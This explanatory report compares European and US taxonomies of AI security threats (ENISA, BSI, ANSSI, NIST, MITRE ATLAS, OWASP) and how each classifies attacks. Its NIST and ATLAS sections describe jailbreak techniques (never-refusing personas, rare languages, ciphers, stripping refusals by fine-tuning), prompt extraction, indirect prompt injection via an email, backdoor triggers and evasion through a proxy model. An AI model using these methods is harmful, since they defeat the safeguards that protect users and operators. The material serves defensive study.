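# European and US-Origin Taxonomies of AI Security Threats Compared

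## What are these documents, and who writes them?

A taxonomy of AI security threats names the ways of attacking an AI system and sorts them into categories by a stated principle. An AI system here means the model together with the software, data stores, interfaces and tools around it. Conventional cybersecurity has similar catalogues, but they leave gaps when a program contains a model that learned its behaviour from data. An attacker can change such a model's behaviour by tampering with that data, without touching the code, and can sometimes extract confidential information from the model by asking the right questions. Engineers and auditors need common names for these attacks before they can test for them.

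This report compares documents from six publishers. The European publishers are ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the national cybersecurity authorities of Germany (BSI) and France (ANSSI). The American publishers are NIST, a federal standards body; MITRE, a non-profit research company; and OWASP, a foundation that relies on volunteers.

### The six publishers

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, published its taxonomy of AI threats, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, in 2020. A working group that included members from Airbus, AXA, Mastercard, BSI and Italy's data protection authority supported ENISA on the report, and its legal notice describes it as information only. ENISA has existed since 2004, and the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 strengthened it. The agency contributes to EU cyber policy, supports certification schemes and cooperates with member states, but it cannot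 order a company to secure its AI.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reports to the interior ministry, protects federal networks and certifies IT products. Its French counterpart, ANSSI, works under the prime minister. ANSSI promotes applying existing cyber regulations and drafting new rules for AI, according to its overview page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. In August 2025, BSI and ANSSI issued a paper on "zero trust" for applications that use large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots). Under zero trust, a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). BSI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and many other agencies co-signed ANSSI's *Building Trust in AI Through a Cyber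 Risk-Based Approach* (2025), a risk analysis for the Paris AI summit.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, works to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. It does not regulate AI. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), states that its guidance is voluntary and has no force of law.

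MITRE is a private organisation that runs federally funded research and development centres in the US. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) loosely describes MITRE itself as such a centre. Security professionals know MITRE for ATT&CK, a catalogue of what hackers do in conventional networks, which MITRE (2026) called "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI.

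OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, became known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project now maintains a similar list for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) reports that the project has more than 30,000 members worldwide and that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest edition. The 30,000 are members on LinkedIn, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of authorship. Security companies such as F5 and WitnessAI sponsor the project.

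"US-origin" is therefore a safe label for the publishers, which are a federal agency, a company that manages federal research centres and a foundation with its legal home in the United States. It is much less safe for the authors or their ideas. NIST's 2025 edition has co-authors from Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute, and Cisco describes the work as a "transatlantic partnership". OWASP's contributors come from around the world. The European documents also draw on other agencies' work. ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) refers readers to NIST alongside ENISA and BSI, and takes its division of attacks from CNIL, the French data protection authority. When BSI and NIST use the same concept, both may have taken it from the international research literature.

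"European" also has a narrow meaning, covering one EU agency and the authorities of two member states. The British bodies that co-wrote or co-signed several of these documents are outside the EU.

### Five kinds of document

NIST and ENISA publish taxonomies in the strict sense. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goal and the stage of learning when the attack occurs, while ENISA's relates threats to the assets they endanger.

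ATLAS is a knowledge base of techniques that attackers may use, which MITRE keeps extending. MITRE groups the techniques under tactics, meaning the attacker's aims at different points in an operation, and adds countermeasures and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release also introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. For example, "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. In a May post, MITRE (2026) reported work on scripts that imitate attacks on an organisation's chatbot so that defenders can practise against them.

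OWASP's Top 10 is a ranked list of risks. Each entry describes the risk, its attack scenarios and possible countermeasures, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. OWASP publishes a separate Top 10 for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools.

The authorities ANSSI and BSI write guides that advise organisations on what to do. ANSSI gives numbered recommendations, such as R2, which is to carry out a risk analysis before the training phase. BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025) is less prescriptive. It gives an overview of risks and countermeasures that a company or public authority can use as the basis for its own analysis.

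Unlike all of these, a legal requirement has legal consequences if ignored. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect those systems against a handful of named attacks. ENISA points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it unlawful to process personal data without appropriate security.

### Why risks and attacks do not match one to one

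An attack is something a person does. A risk, as Vassilev and colleagues use the word, is a measure of how much a possible event threatens someone and how severe the outcome would be. The event may or may not be an attack.

OWASP's 2026 list shows the difficulty. In the order that SC Media gives, the ten risks are:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain
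5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Prompt injection is an attack, while sensitive information disclosure is a result that an attacker can bring about through prompt injection or other means. Excessive agency is a design flaw in which developers give a system more permissions or freedom than its task needs. Misinformation can arise without an attacker. Pairing OWASP's ten categories with NIST's attack classes will therefore count some incidents twice and leave others unmatched.

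Rank is a further complication because it reflects a judgement about frequency and harm at a particular date. In 2026, OWASP gave a community vote 75% of the weight and incident data 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP attributes this to years of defensive work that have stopped many such attacks from succeeding. That may be right, but a record of successful attacks cannot distinguish attacks that defenders block from attacks that few people try. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the vote and the incident data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure. Vassilev and colleagues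 avoid the problem by not recommending how much risk is acceptable, which they consider too dependent on context.

### The basic attacks

An *evasion attack* is an input that someone crafts to make a deployed model err. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera software read it as a speed limit sign. BSI also applies the term to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safety restrictions.

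A *poisoning attack* tampers with training data or with the model itself so that the model later misbehaves. For example, a spammer might open hundreds of accounts and mark his own messages as "not spam" until the filter learns to let them through. Spam filters were among the early targets, and Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning of email classification back to 2008. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small square of white pixels in an image given to a classifier.

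In a *privacy attack*, someone queries a model to recover information about its training data, its users or the model itself. For example, a stranger might type the first half of a person's contact details into a chatbot and receive the phone number, because the model memorised it in training. In conventional cybersecurity, this would be called a confidentiality problem. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy" for leaks of personal data and leaks about the model alike, so copying a competitor's model by querying it counts as a privacy attack even when no personal data leaks.

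*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise her inbox, where one email contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes commands typed into an ordinary form field.

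A *supply chain attack* compromises a component from an outside source, such as a dataset, a pre-trained model, a library or a plugin. For example, a small firm might download a free model whose uploader has built in a backdoor. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace the content.

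These names overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Poisoning is a method, the supply chain is a route, and privacy refers to the attacker's goal. The attack on the firm with the free model was both a poisoning and a supply chain attack, so each publisher has to decide how to classify it.

### Which systems, and which failures

Predictive AI produces a label or a number, such as "spam" or the likely price of a house. Generative AI produces content such as text, images or video. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on the two separately, partly because generative systems have an extra category of attack, misuse, in which someone bypasses the owner's restrictions on a model's output. The two overlap, since a generative model can also do predictive work such as judging whether a review is positive. In March 2025 they still described most industrial applications as predictive.

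The documents cover different kinds of AI. ANSSI's guide covers only systems built on LLMs and focuses on text output. BSI includes image and video generators, and OWASP's list covers LLM applications. ENISA's 2020 report covers AI in general and was written before LLM chatbots were widely used. A bank that runs only a fraud detection model will therefore find NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI or ENISA's report more useful than ANSSI's guide.

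Publishers also have to decide whether accidents count as security threats. ANSSI's short definition paper, *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, says that cybersecurity deals with deliberate malice, while unreliable answers, including "hallucinations" (confident false statements), belong to safety. ANSSI acknowledges that the two can overlap. In one of its examples, an AI system writes rules for a firewall, the filter between a network and the outside, and mistakenly makes them too lax. An intruder could then get in, although nobody attacked the AI. ANSSI considers such failures only for their effect on cybersecurity.

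Vassilev and colleagues similarly leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and they leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. In a slide presentation, Vassilev treats adversarial risk as one of two general categories of risk. ENISA has a wider scope and includes robustness against natural variation in data as part of cybersecurity for AI. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy unprovoked, OWASP classifies this as misinformation, whereas NIST and ANSSI would not count it as an attack.

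### Current editions

The table gives the latest known editions as of December 2026.

| Publisher | Document | Edition | What it classifies | Intended reader | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* | December 2020 | Assets of AI systems and threats to them | Policy-makers, authors of guidelines and sector risk assessments | Information only |
| BSI | *Generative AI Models* | 21 January 2025 | Risks of generative models, with countermeasures | Companies and public authorities | Advice |
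| ANSSI | *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* | Version 1.0, 29 April 2024 | Attack scenarios, with numbered recommendations | Developers, administrators, IT and security managers, users | Advice, "as is" |
| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025) | March 2025 | Attacks and mitigations | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Voluntary |
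| MITRE | ATLAS | Continuous; version 5.4.0 in February 2026 | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Security teams | Voluntary |
| OWASP | *Top 10 for LLM Applications* | 2026 edition, announced 2 September | Ten ranked risks | Developers and security teams | Voluntary |
| European Union | Artificial Intelligence Act | Regulation of 2024 | AI systems, by level of risk | Companies that make or use AI, and authorities | Binding law |

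ENISA does not appear to have replaced its 2020 taxonomy. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025) still cited it in June 2025, and ENISA's July paper on frontier AI (ENISA, 2026) gives recommendations for facing "machine-speed threats". BSI updates its overview continuously. The January 2025 edition was still on its website in October 2025, but it is worth checking for a newer one. In August 2026 ANSSI still gave 29 April 2024 as the publication date of its guide, but the agency's overview page lists 27 September 2024, which conflicts with the date in the document.

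The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is "maintained annually", according to Vassilev's slides, but in November 2026 NIST's catalogue page still showed the March 2025 edition as final. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on page x and left the correction for a future revision. Page x holds part of the index of attack types, which people copy when they match NIST's classes to another scheme.

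ATLAS changes much faster. MITRE counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the November release. Comparisons between schemes can therefore go out of date within months, and some are already out of date when published. In January 2026, for example, the French AI association Hub France IA (2026) reviewed the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, ten months after the new edition came out.

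## How do NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP sort attacks on AI?

The three American publishers use different criteria to sort attacks and risks. For NIST, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by features such as what the attacker wants and controls. MITRE arranges the techniques in ATLAS by stage of an attacker's operation, and OWASP ranks risks by importance. All three schemes include prompt injection and poisoning, but their categories serve different purposes.

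### NIST's five dimensions

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks by five features: the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The type of system, predictive or generative, matters most because it changes the options for the other four features.

Machine learning has a training stage, in which a developer fits the model to data, and a deployment stage, in which the model handles new inputs. Poisoning happens during training. The attacker may insert or alter training examples (data poisoning) or change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour (model poisoning). Model poisoning is a particular danger in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and any one of them could send a harmful update. Evasion and privacy attacks happen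 at deployment. A backdoor usually involves both stages, since the attacker plants the trigger in the training data and later includes it in an input to the deployed model.

Training a generative model takes more steps. A developer pre-trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build applications, and then fine-tunes it with smaller sets of examples and human feedback, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. Different organisations often carry out these steps, so tampering at one company can affect products at many others. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on deployed models to four common practices. Developers put their own instructions before the user's text, systems fetch outside documents while running, other software acts on a model's output without human supervision, and agents feed the result of one step into the next.

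An attacker's goal can be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, and generative AI adds misuse as a fourth goal. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. In one early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that it was of little use. An energy-latency attack has a similar aim but needs no access to the training data, because the attacker sends inputs that take the model a great deal of computation. An integrity attack makes the system produce the result the attacker wants, such as a "clean" verdict on a malicious file.

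The fourth dimension, the attacker's capabilities, has six values for predictive AI and four for generative AI.

| Capability | What it means | Type of AI | Typical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or changing training examples | Both | Data poisoning, backdoors |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Both | Model poisoning, removal of safety training |
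| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the answers | Both | Black-box evasion, prompt injection, model extraction |
| Testing data control | Changing the inputs to a deployed model | Predictive | Evasion, triggering a backdoor |
| Source code control | Changing the learning algorithm or its libraries | Predictive | Backdoors |
| Label limit | Having no say over the labels on training examples | Predictive | Clean-label poisoning |
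| Resource control | Changing documents or web pages that the model will read | Generative | Indirect prompt injection |

Label limit is an odd entry because it is a restriction on the attacker, though a realistic one. Someone who wants to corrupt a malware detector can submit files to a platform that collects samples, but the platform's antivirus tools decide each file's label.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, black-box and gray-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. The white-box assumption is very strong, and researchers adopt it mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box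 attacks are more practical, and recent ones typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack with full knowledge of it and then try that attack on the real target. This often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

Real attackers may use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which did not require the optimisation methods that dominate the research literature. NIST's taxonomy can describe these attacks as evasion at deployment, but it puts a blurred logo in the same class as a carefully calculated change to a few pixels.

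### The predictive and generative trees

Vassilev and colleagues give each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and list the classes in an index with separate branches for predictive and generative AI. The table follows the index.

| Index heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Data poisoning, model poisoning, clean-label poisoning, energy-latency | Data poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
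| Integrity (.02) | Evasion, black-box evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, model poisoning | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, prompt extraction, data extraction, training data attacks, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |
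| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs, which makes it harder to notice than poisoning that degrades the whole model. Membership inference determines whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. Property inference reveals general properties of the training data as a whole, and reconstruction recovers the content of individual records.

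The generative tree has more privacy classes because a chatbot holds more than its training data. It may have confidential instructions from its developer, documents fetched for the current question and access to the user's accounts. In prompt extraction, the attacker obtains the developer's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain models and datasets. An attacker can also use the model to get information from its user. In one demonstration, researchers injected instructions that made a chatbot persuade the user to reveal a name and then send it to the attacker.

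Misuse appears only in the generative tree. In the other three cases, the attacker harms the system, its owner or the people whose data it holds. In a misuse attack, the attacker wants the system to work but must get around a restriction its owner has imposed. A house-price model has no forbidden outputs, so an attacker has little to gain from misusing it in this sense. A general-purpose chatbot may be able to write malware but refuse to do so.

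Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of manual jailbreaks. Some make the model's objectives conflict, for example by asking it to adopt a persona that never refuses or to begin its answer with words of agreement. Others exploit gaps in its safety training. If a model understands a rare language or a simple cipher, but its developers trained it to refuse mostly in English, a harmful request in either may succeed. An attacker with access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service may be able to remove the refusals altogether.

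The taxonomy does not distinguish between types of forbidden content. Vassilev and colleagues reason that the techniques for getting past restrictions are often the same whatever content is restricted. This keeps the scheme manageable, but it puts an attack that elicits a rude poem in the same class as one that elicits instructions for a weapon.

The index differs in places from the rest of the document, so readers who copy it into another scheme may need to check it. It lists supply chain attacks at the top level beside the four attacker goals, although the supply chain is a way into a system rather than a goal. The diagrams of the two trees have only goals at the top level. Under misuse, the index lists only prompt injection, while the generative diagram also includes poisoning and the removal of safety training. The generative branch of the index omits model extraction, but the text describes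 how researchers recovered hidden details of commercial language models by querying them.

The identifiers are also inconsistent. Model poisoning has three, under availability, integrity and supply chain, while data poisoning has the same one throughout. In the index, NISTAML.037 is "Training Data Attacks" under privacy, but in the text it marks a passage about poisoning during training. A spreadsheet that lists only the identifiers will therefore mislead readers in places.

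### What changed from the 2023 edition

NIST published the 2023 edition in January 2024 with much the same framework. The abstract already listed types of machine learning, lifecycle stages, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the 2025 edition, NIST highlighted the new index and a restructured section on generative AI that reflects how businesses now use the technology.

The fourth goal also changed. In the earlier edition, according to SC Media, the category exclusive to generative AI was "abuse", which covered using AI to produce malicious content such as phishing emails or malware. The 2025 edition calls it "misuse enablement" and defines it by the circumvention of technical restrictions, which makes it easier to decide whether an attack has happened. For example, if a fraudster asks a chatbot for a persuasive email and the chatbot has no restriction on writing one,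 the use is harmful but the fraudster hasn't circumvented anything. The 2025 edition still lists "abuse" as a keyword, so a search for it will find the document.

### The limits of NIST's mitigations

Vassilev and colleagues pair the attacks with mitigations but warn that the evidence for most of these mitigations comes from tests rather than proofs. Cryptographers can prove that some algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms.

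The record on evasion is discouraging. Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. Vassilev and colleagues single out three approaches that have held up better:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
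- Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input and takes the most likely answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for some inputs and for changes of limited size.
- Formal verification proves properties of the network itself. It demands a great deal of computation and does not yet scale to large models.

Defences against poisoning have similar gaps. Developers can look for suspicious training examples, but this works best when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data. Some tools try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, and attackers can use triggers that change with the image.

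For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues recommend training, filters, monitoring and limits on queries, but say that current models remain highly vulnerable. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will produce that behaviour, so training that makes it rarer does not remove the problem. As a fallback, they recommend designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, gave similar advice in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, calling for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access and do.

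Defences are also difficult to compare because researchers make different assumptions and use different tests. A defence that stops 90% of attacks in one paper may be weaker than one that stops 70% in another. A taxonomy can match defences to attacks, but a buyer still needs tests against an attacker who knows about the defence.

### How ATLAS breaks an attack into steps

ATLAS uses the vocabulary of ATT&CK. For example, getting access to a model is a tactic, and each way of doing it is a technique. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques, such as direct and indirect injection under prompt injection. MITRE links each mitigation to the techniques it counters. Each case study describes an incident or research demonstration as a series of steps and gives the technique used in each.

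The matrix on the ATLAS website has a column for each tactic, with its techniques listed underneath. Most of the columns would be familiar to someone who defends ordinary networks. According to the October 2021 change log, MITRE ATLAS (2021) had 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. Vectra AI names them as model access, which covers how an attacker interacts with a model, and attack staging, which covers preparing an attack against it.

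A case involving Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, shows how this works. Its product used a machine learning model to score incoming mail, and researchers wanted to get malicious messages past it without any inside knowledge. The steps were:

1. The researchers sent a large number of emails through the product and collected the scores, which it exposed in the message headers. This is model access, through ordinary use of a product.
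2. They used the emails and scores to train a substitute model that imitated the original. This is attack staging, and the technique is the creation of a proxy model.
3. They searched the substitute for words that raised or lowered a message's score. This is still attack staging, because the target has not yet received an attack.
4. They wrote malicious emails with favourable words, and the real filter let them through. The technique is evasion of a model, which ATLAS places under several tactics because an attacker may use it to get into a system, to avoid detection or to do damage.

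In NIST's terms, the whole sequence is one black-box evasion attack by transfer from a substitute model. The ATLAS version is more useful to Proofpoint's engineers because it shows where they could have intervened, for instance by hiding the scores that the researchers used as training data. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the case was a demonstration and did not lead to attacks in the wild.

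MITRE grades techniques by maturity because of this difference between a demonstration and a real attack. The grade above "feasible" is "demonstrated", which requires a successful red team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or a demonstration on a realistic system. For "realized", an actual attacker must have used the technique in an incident. The Proofpoint case on its own would support only "demonstrated". Readers can now filter the ATLAS matrix by grade, which MITRE describes as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

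The grades depend on the kind of evidence, not the amount, so one confirmed incident is enough for the top grade. A low grade may mean that victims have not published anything, so "feasible" does not necessarily mean "unlikely".

| Date | Source of count | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | MITRE ATLAS | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 |
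| September 2025 | MITRE | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | Vectra AI | 16 | 84 | Not given | Not given | 42 |

The number of techniques in ATLAS more than doubled in the four years to September 2025. If a security vendor's November figures are right, ATLAS then gained 18 techniques and nine case studies in about two months. Much of the recent work concerns agents, and the September release included techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity.

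MITRE updated ATLAS at irregular intervals until 2025. Its change log has entries for 18 months between June 2021 and October 2025, with only three in 2024. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so the figures in the table are historical, and anyone who quotes a count or maps a product to ATLAS should give the version number. MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. This should broaden coverage, although companies that discuss their failures publicly will probably remain over-represented in the case studies. The project behind these changes included Microsoft, Siemens, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business.

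### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP (2026) released the Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August, a month before the press announcement. Only the top two entries kept their 2025 rankings. The table follows *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the changes by the security vendor Invicti.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning or change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Now includes attacks across media, such as text hidden in images, and injections that persist in memory |
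| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more freedom or permissions than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Now includes misplaced trust in models and other components |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Now includes tampering through fine-tuning |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that are cheap to send but expensive to answer, especially for reasoning models |
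| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False output that people or software rely on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A broader version of "system prompt leakage" |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the databases from which a model retrieves documents |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Excessive agency rose three places, which Invicti attributes to the spread of agents in organisations, and unbounded consumption rose four. Both risks depend heavily on how the model is deployed. A chatbot that can only answer questions cannot delete a customer's files, and a company can cap its spending on an expensive model. Improper output handling fell five places, the largest drop on the list, but it can still cause harm. If a web page displays a model's output without checking it, an attacker may be able to run code in a visitor's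 browser.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP based earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It left about 14% of the records out of the analysis because they had too little detail to classify.

OWASP's leads told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the incident record counts for only a quarter of the ranking so that it can move an entry by a tier when perception and evidence are far apart, without letting imperfect data rewrite the list. This is a sensible compromise for a first attempt, though the choice of a quarter is a judgement. If the record had counted for half, misinformation might well have ranked higher and prompt injection lower.

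The vote and the incident record disagreed most clearly over prompt injection, which voters ranked first but the incident record alone would have kept off the list. It finished first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure, which Invicti describes as the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed. If OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings, with weights of 75% for the vote and 25% for incidents, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (a vote rank of one and an incident rank of 11 or worse). Sensitive information disclosure would have beaten it with a score of 2 if it came second in both rankings. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks, or the agreement was looser than Invicti suggests.

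Misinformation, by contrast, ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The way incidents reach the databases may partly explain this. A false answer that causes harm can reach the news and then a database of AI harms even if nobody attacked anything. A company may not disclose a successful prompt injection, or the record may list it under its consequence, such as a data leak. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incident data shows what has caused harm. This is broadly right, but the data covers only harm that somebody has reported and classified.

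In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency, which is hard to reconcile with Invicti's account. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has an interest in that reading. The safest conclusion is that both kinds of evidence support ranking excessive agency high, but don't settle whether it belongs above or below sensitive information disclosure.

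### The older Machine Learning Top 10

OWASP also has a list for machine learning in general, the Machine Learning Security Top 10, which has stayed at the draft stage. Its ten entries are:

1. input manipulation, which includes evasion
2. data poisoning
3. model inversion, or the reconstruction of training data
4. membership inference
5. model theft
6. AI supply chain attacks
7. transfer learning attacks, in which an attacker trains a model on one task and adapts it to another so that it misbehaves
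8. model skewing, in which an attacker shifts the training data, for example through false feedback
9. output integrity attacks, in which an attacker alters the model's answer before it reaches the recipient
10. model poisoning

This list is much closer to NIST's predictive tree than the LLM list is, because nearly every entry names an attack. The main exception is the ninth entry, which covers tampering with a model's output, such as changing a diagnosis on its way to the doctor. This does not attack the model itself, and Vassilev and colleagues would probably leave it to conventional cybersecurity.

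OWASP's machine learning list is dormant at draft version 0.3, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an unsigned wiki page and a weak source. OWASP's coverage of traditional machine learning is thin. Its LLM list has no entry for evasion of an image classifier, so the developer of a medical scanner would have to use the old draft or turn to NIST.

### What each structure can and cannot express

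NIST's structure is best for stating exactly what a test covered. A tester can use the five dimensions to report that a fraud detection model withstood black-box evasion at deployment by an attacker with query access. This is more precise than "the model resists evasion" and makes clear that the test didn't include poisoning or white-box attacks. However, the taxonomy doesn't represent the order of events. If an intruder steals a password, copies a model and uses the copy to plan an evasion attack, the password theft falls outside the taxonomy. The taxonomy also contains no estimate of how often any attack happens.

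ATLAS can describe the stolen password and the evasion attack as parts of one operation. This suits security teams that look for early signs of an intrusion or plan red team exercises, and the maturity grades show which techniques have a track record. ATLAS is less useful for setting priorities because the matrix does not measure how often techniques are used or how much damage they do. Its structure also assumes an adversary with a plan. A developer who accidentally gives an assistant permission to delete files has created a risk, but nobody has yet carried out a technique.

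OWASP can include that developer's mistake, since excessive agency is a risk whether or not an attacker exploits it. The list helps a small team decide what to look at first, and ten entries are few enough to discuss in a meeting. But a risk can drop off the list because others moved above it, and a ranking for the whole field may be wrong for a given product. For an internal tool that summarises public documents, sensitive information disclosure may hardly matter and misinformation may be the main concern. The ranking also doesn't specify an attacker, so "we have addressed prompt injection" could mean protection against a curious customer typing into a chat window or against a criminal who can edit the web pages that the model reads.

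## How do ENISA, BSI and ANSSI sort attacks on AI?

ENISA lists what an organisation has to protect, then identifies what could harm it, including accidents and lawsuits. BSI groups attacks by what the attacker does to a model, and for generative AI it adds the risks of misuse and of ordinary use. ANSSI has three broad categories of attack and a diagram of the points where an intruder could enter a system built on a language model.

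### ENISA's 2020 threat landscape

ENISA used the same approach for AI as for its annual survey of cyber threats, which identifies critical assets before it assesses threats to them. The reasoning comes from ISO 27005, a widely used standard for managing risk, under which harm arises when a threat exploits a vulnerability in an asset. The method has five steps:

1. State the security properties that the system should have.
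2. Map the system, its components and its connections to other systems.
3. Identify the assets that most need protection.
4. Identify threats that would stop those assets from meeting the objectives.
5. Look for vulnerabilities, usually by checking the system against known attacks.

ENISA largely left the fifth step for later work, because vulnerabilities depend on the particular use and the report covers AI in general.

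An asset is anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore needs protection. ENISA sorts the assets of AI systems into six categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Raw data, labelled data, training and test sets |
| Models | Training algorithms, parameters, trained models |
| Actors | Data scientists, cloud providers, data brokers, end users |
| Processes | Collecting and labelling data, training, maintenance |
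| Environment and tools | Cloud services, software libraries, processors |
| Artefacts | Access control lists, data governance policies, charts |

Some of these are easy to overlook, such as an access control list, which is a table of who may read or change a file. An attacker who can edit the list for a training set can then poison the data without breaking into the model or its code. An engineer who thought only about protecting the model might not have included the list among the things to protect.

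ENISA then considered how each asset could fail, alone or together with others, and identified 74 threats. It sorted them into eight groups from its general threat taxonomy. The table paraphrases ENISA's definitions and adds an example for each.

| Group | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | Malicious acts to steal, alter or destroy a target | A criminal poisons a training set |
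| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over other people's communication | An intruder copies sensor data on its way to a model |
| Physical attacks | Destroying, altering or stealing physical assets, or getting unauthorised access to them | A thief takes a device that has a model on it |
| Unintentional damage | Accidental harm that makes something less useful | An employee corrupts a dataset by mistake |
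| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware or software that doesn't work fully | A worn sensor feeds a model bad readings |
| Outages | Unexpected disruption or loss of quality in a service | A cloud provider goes offline |
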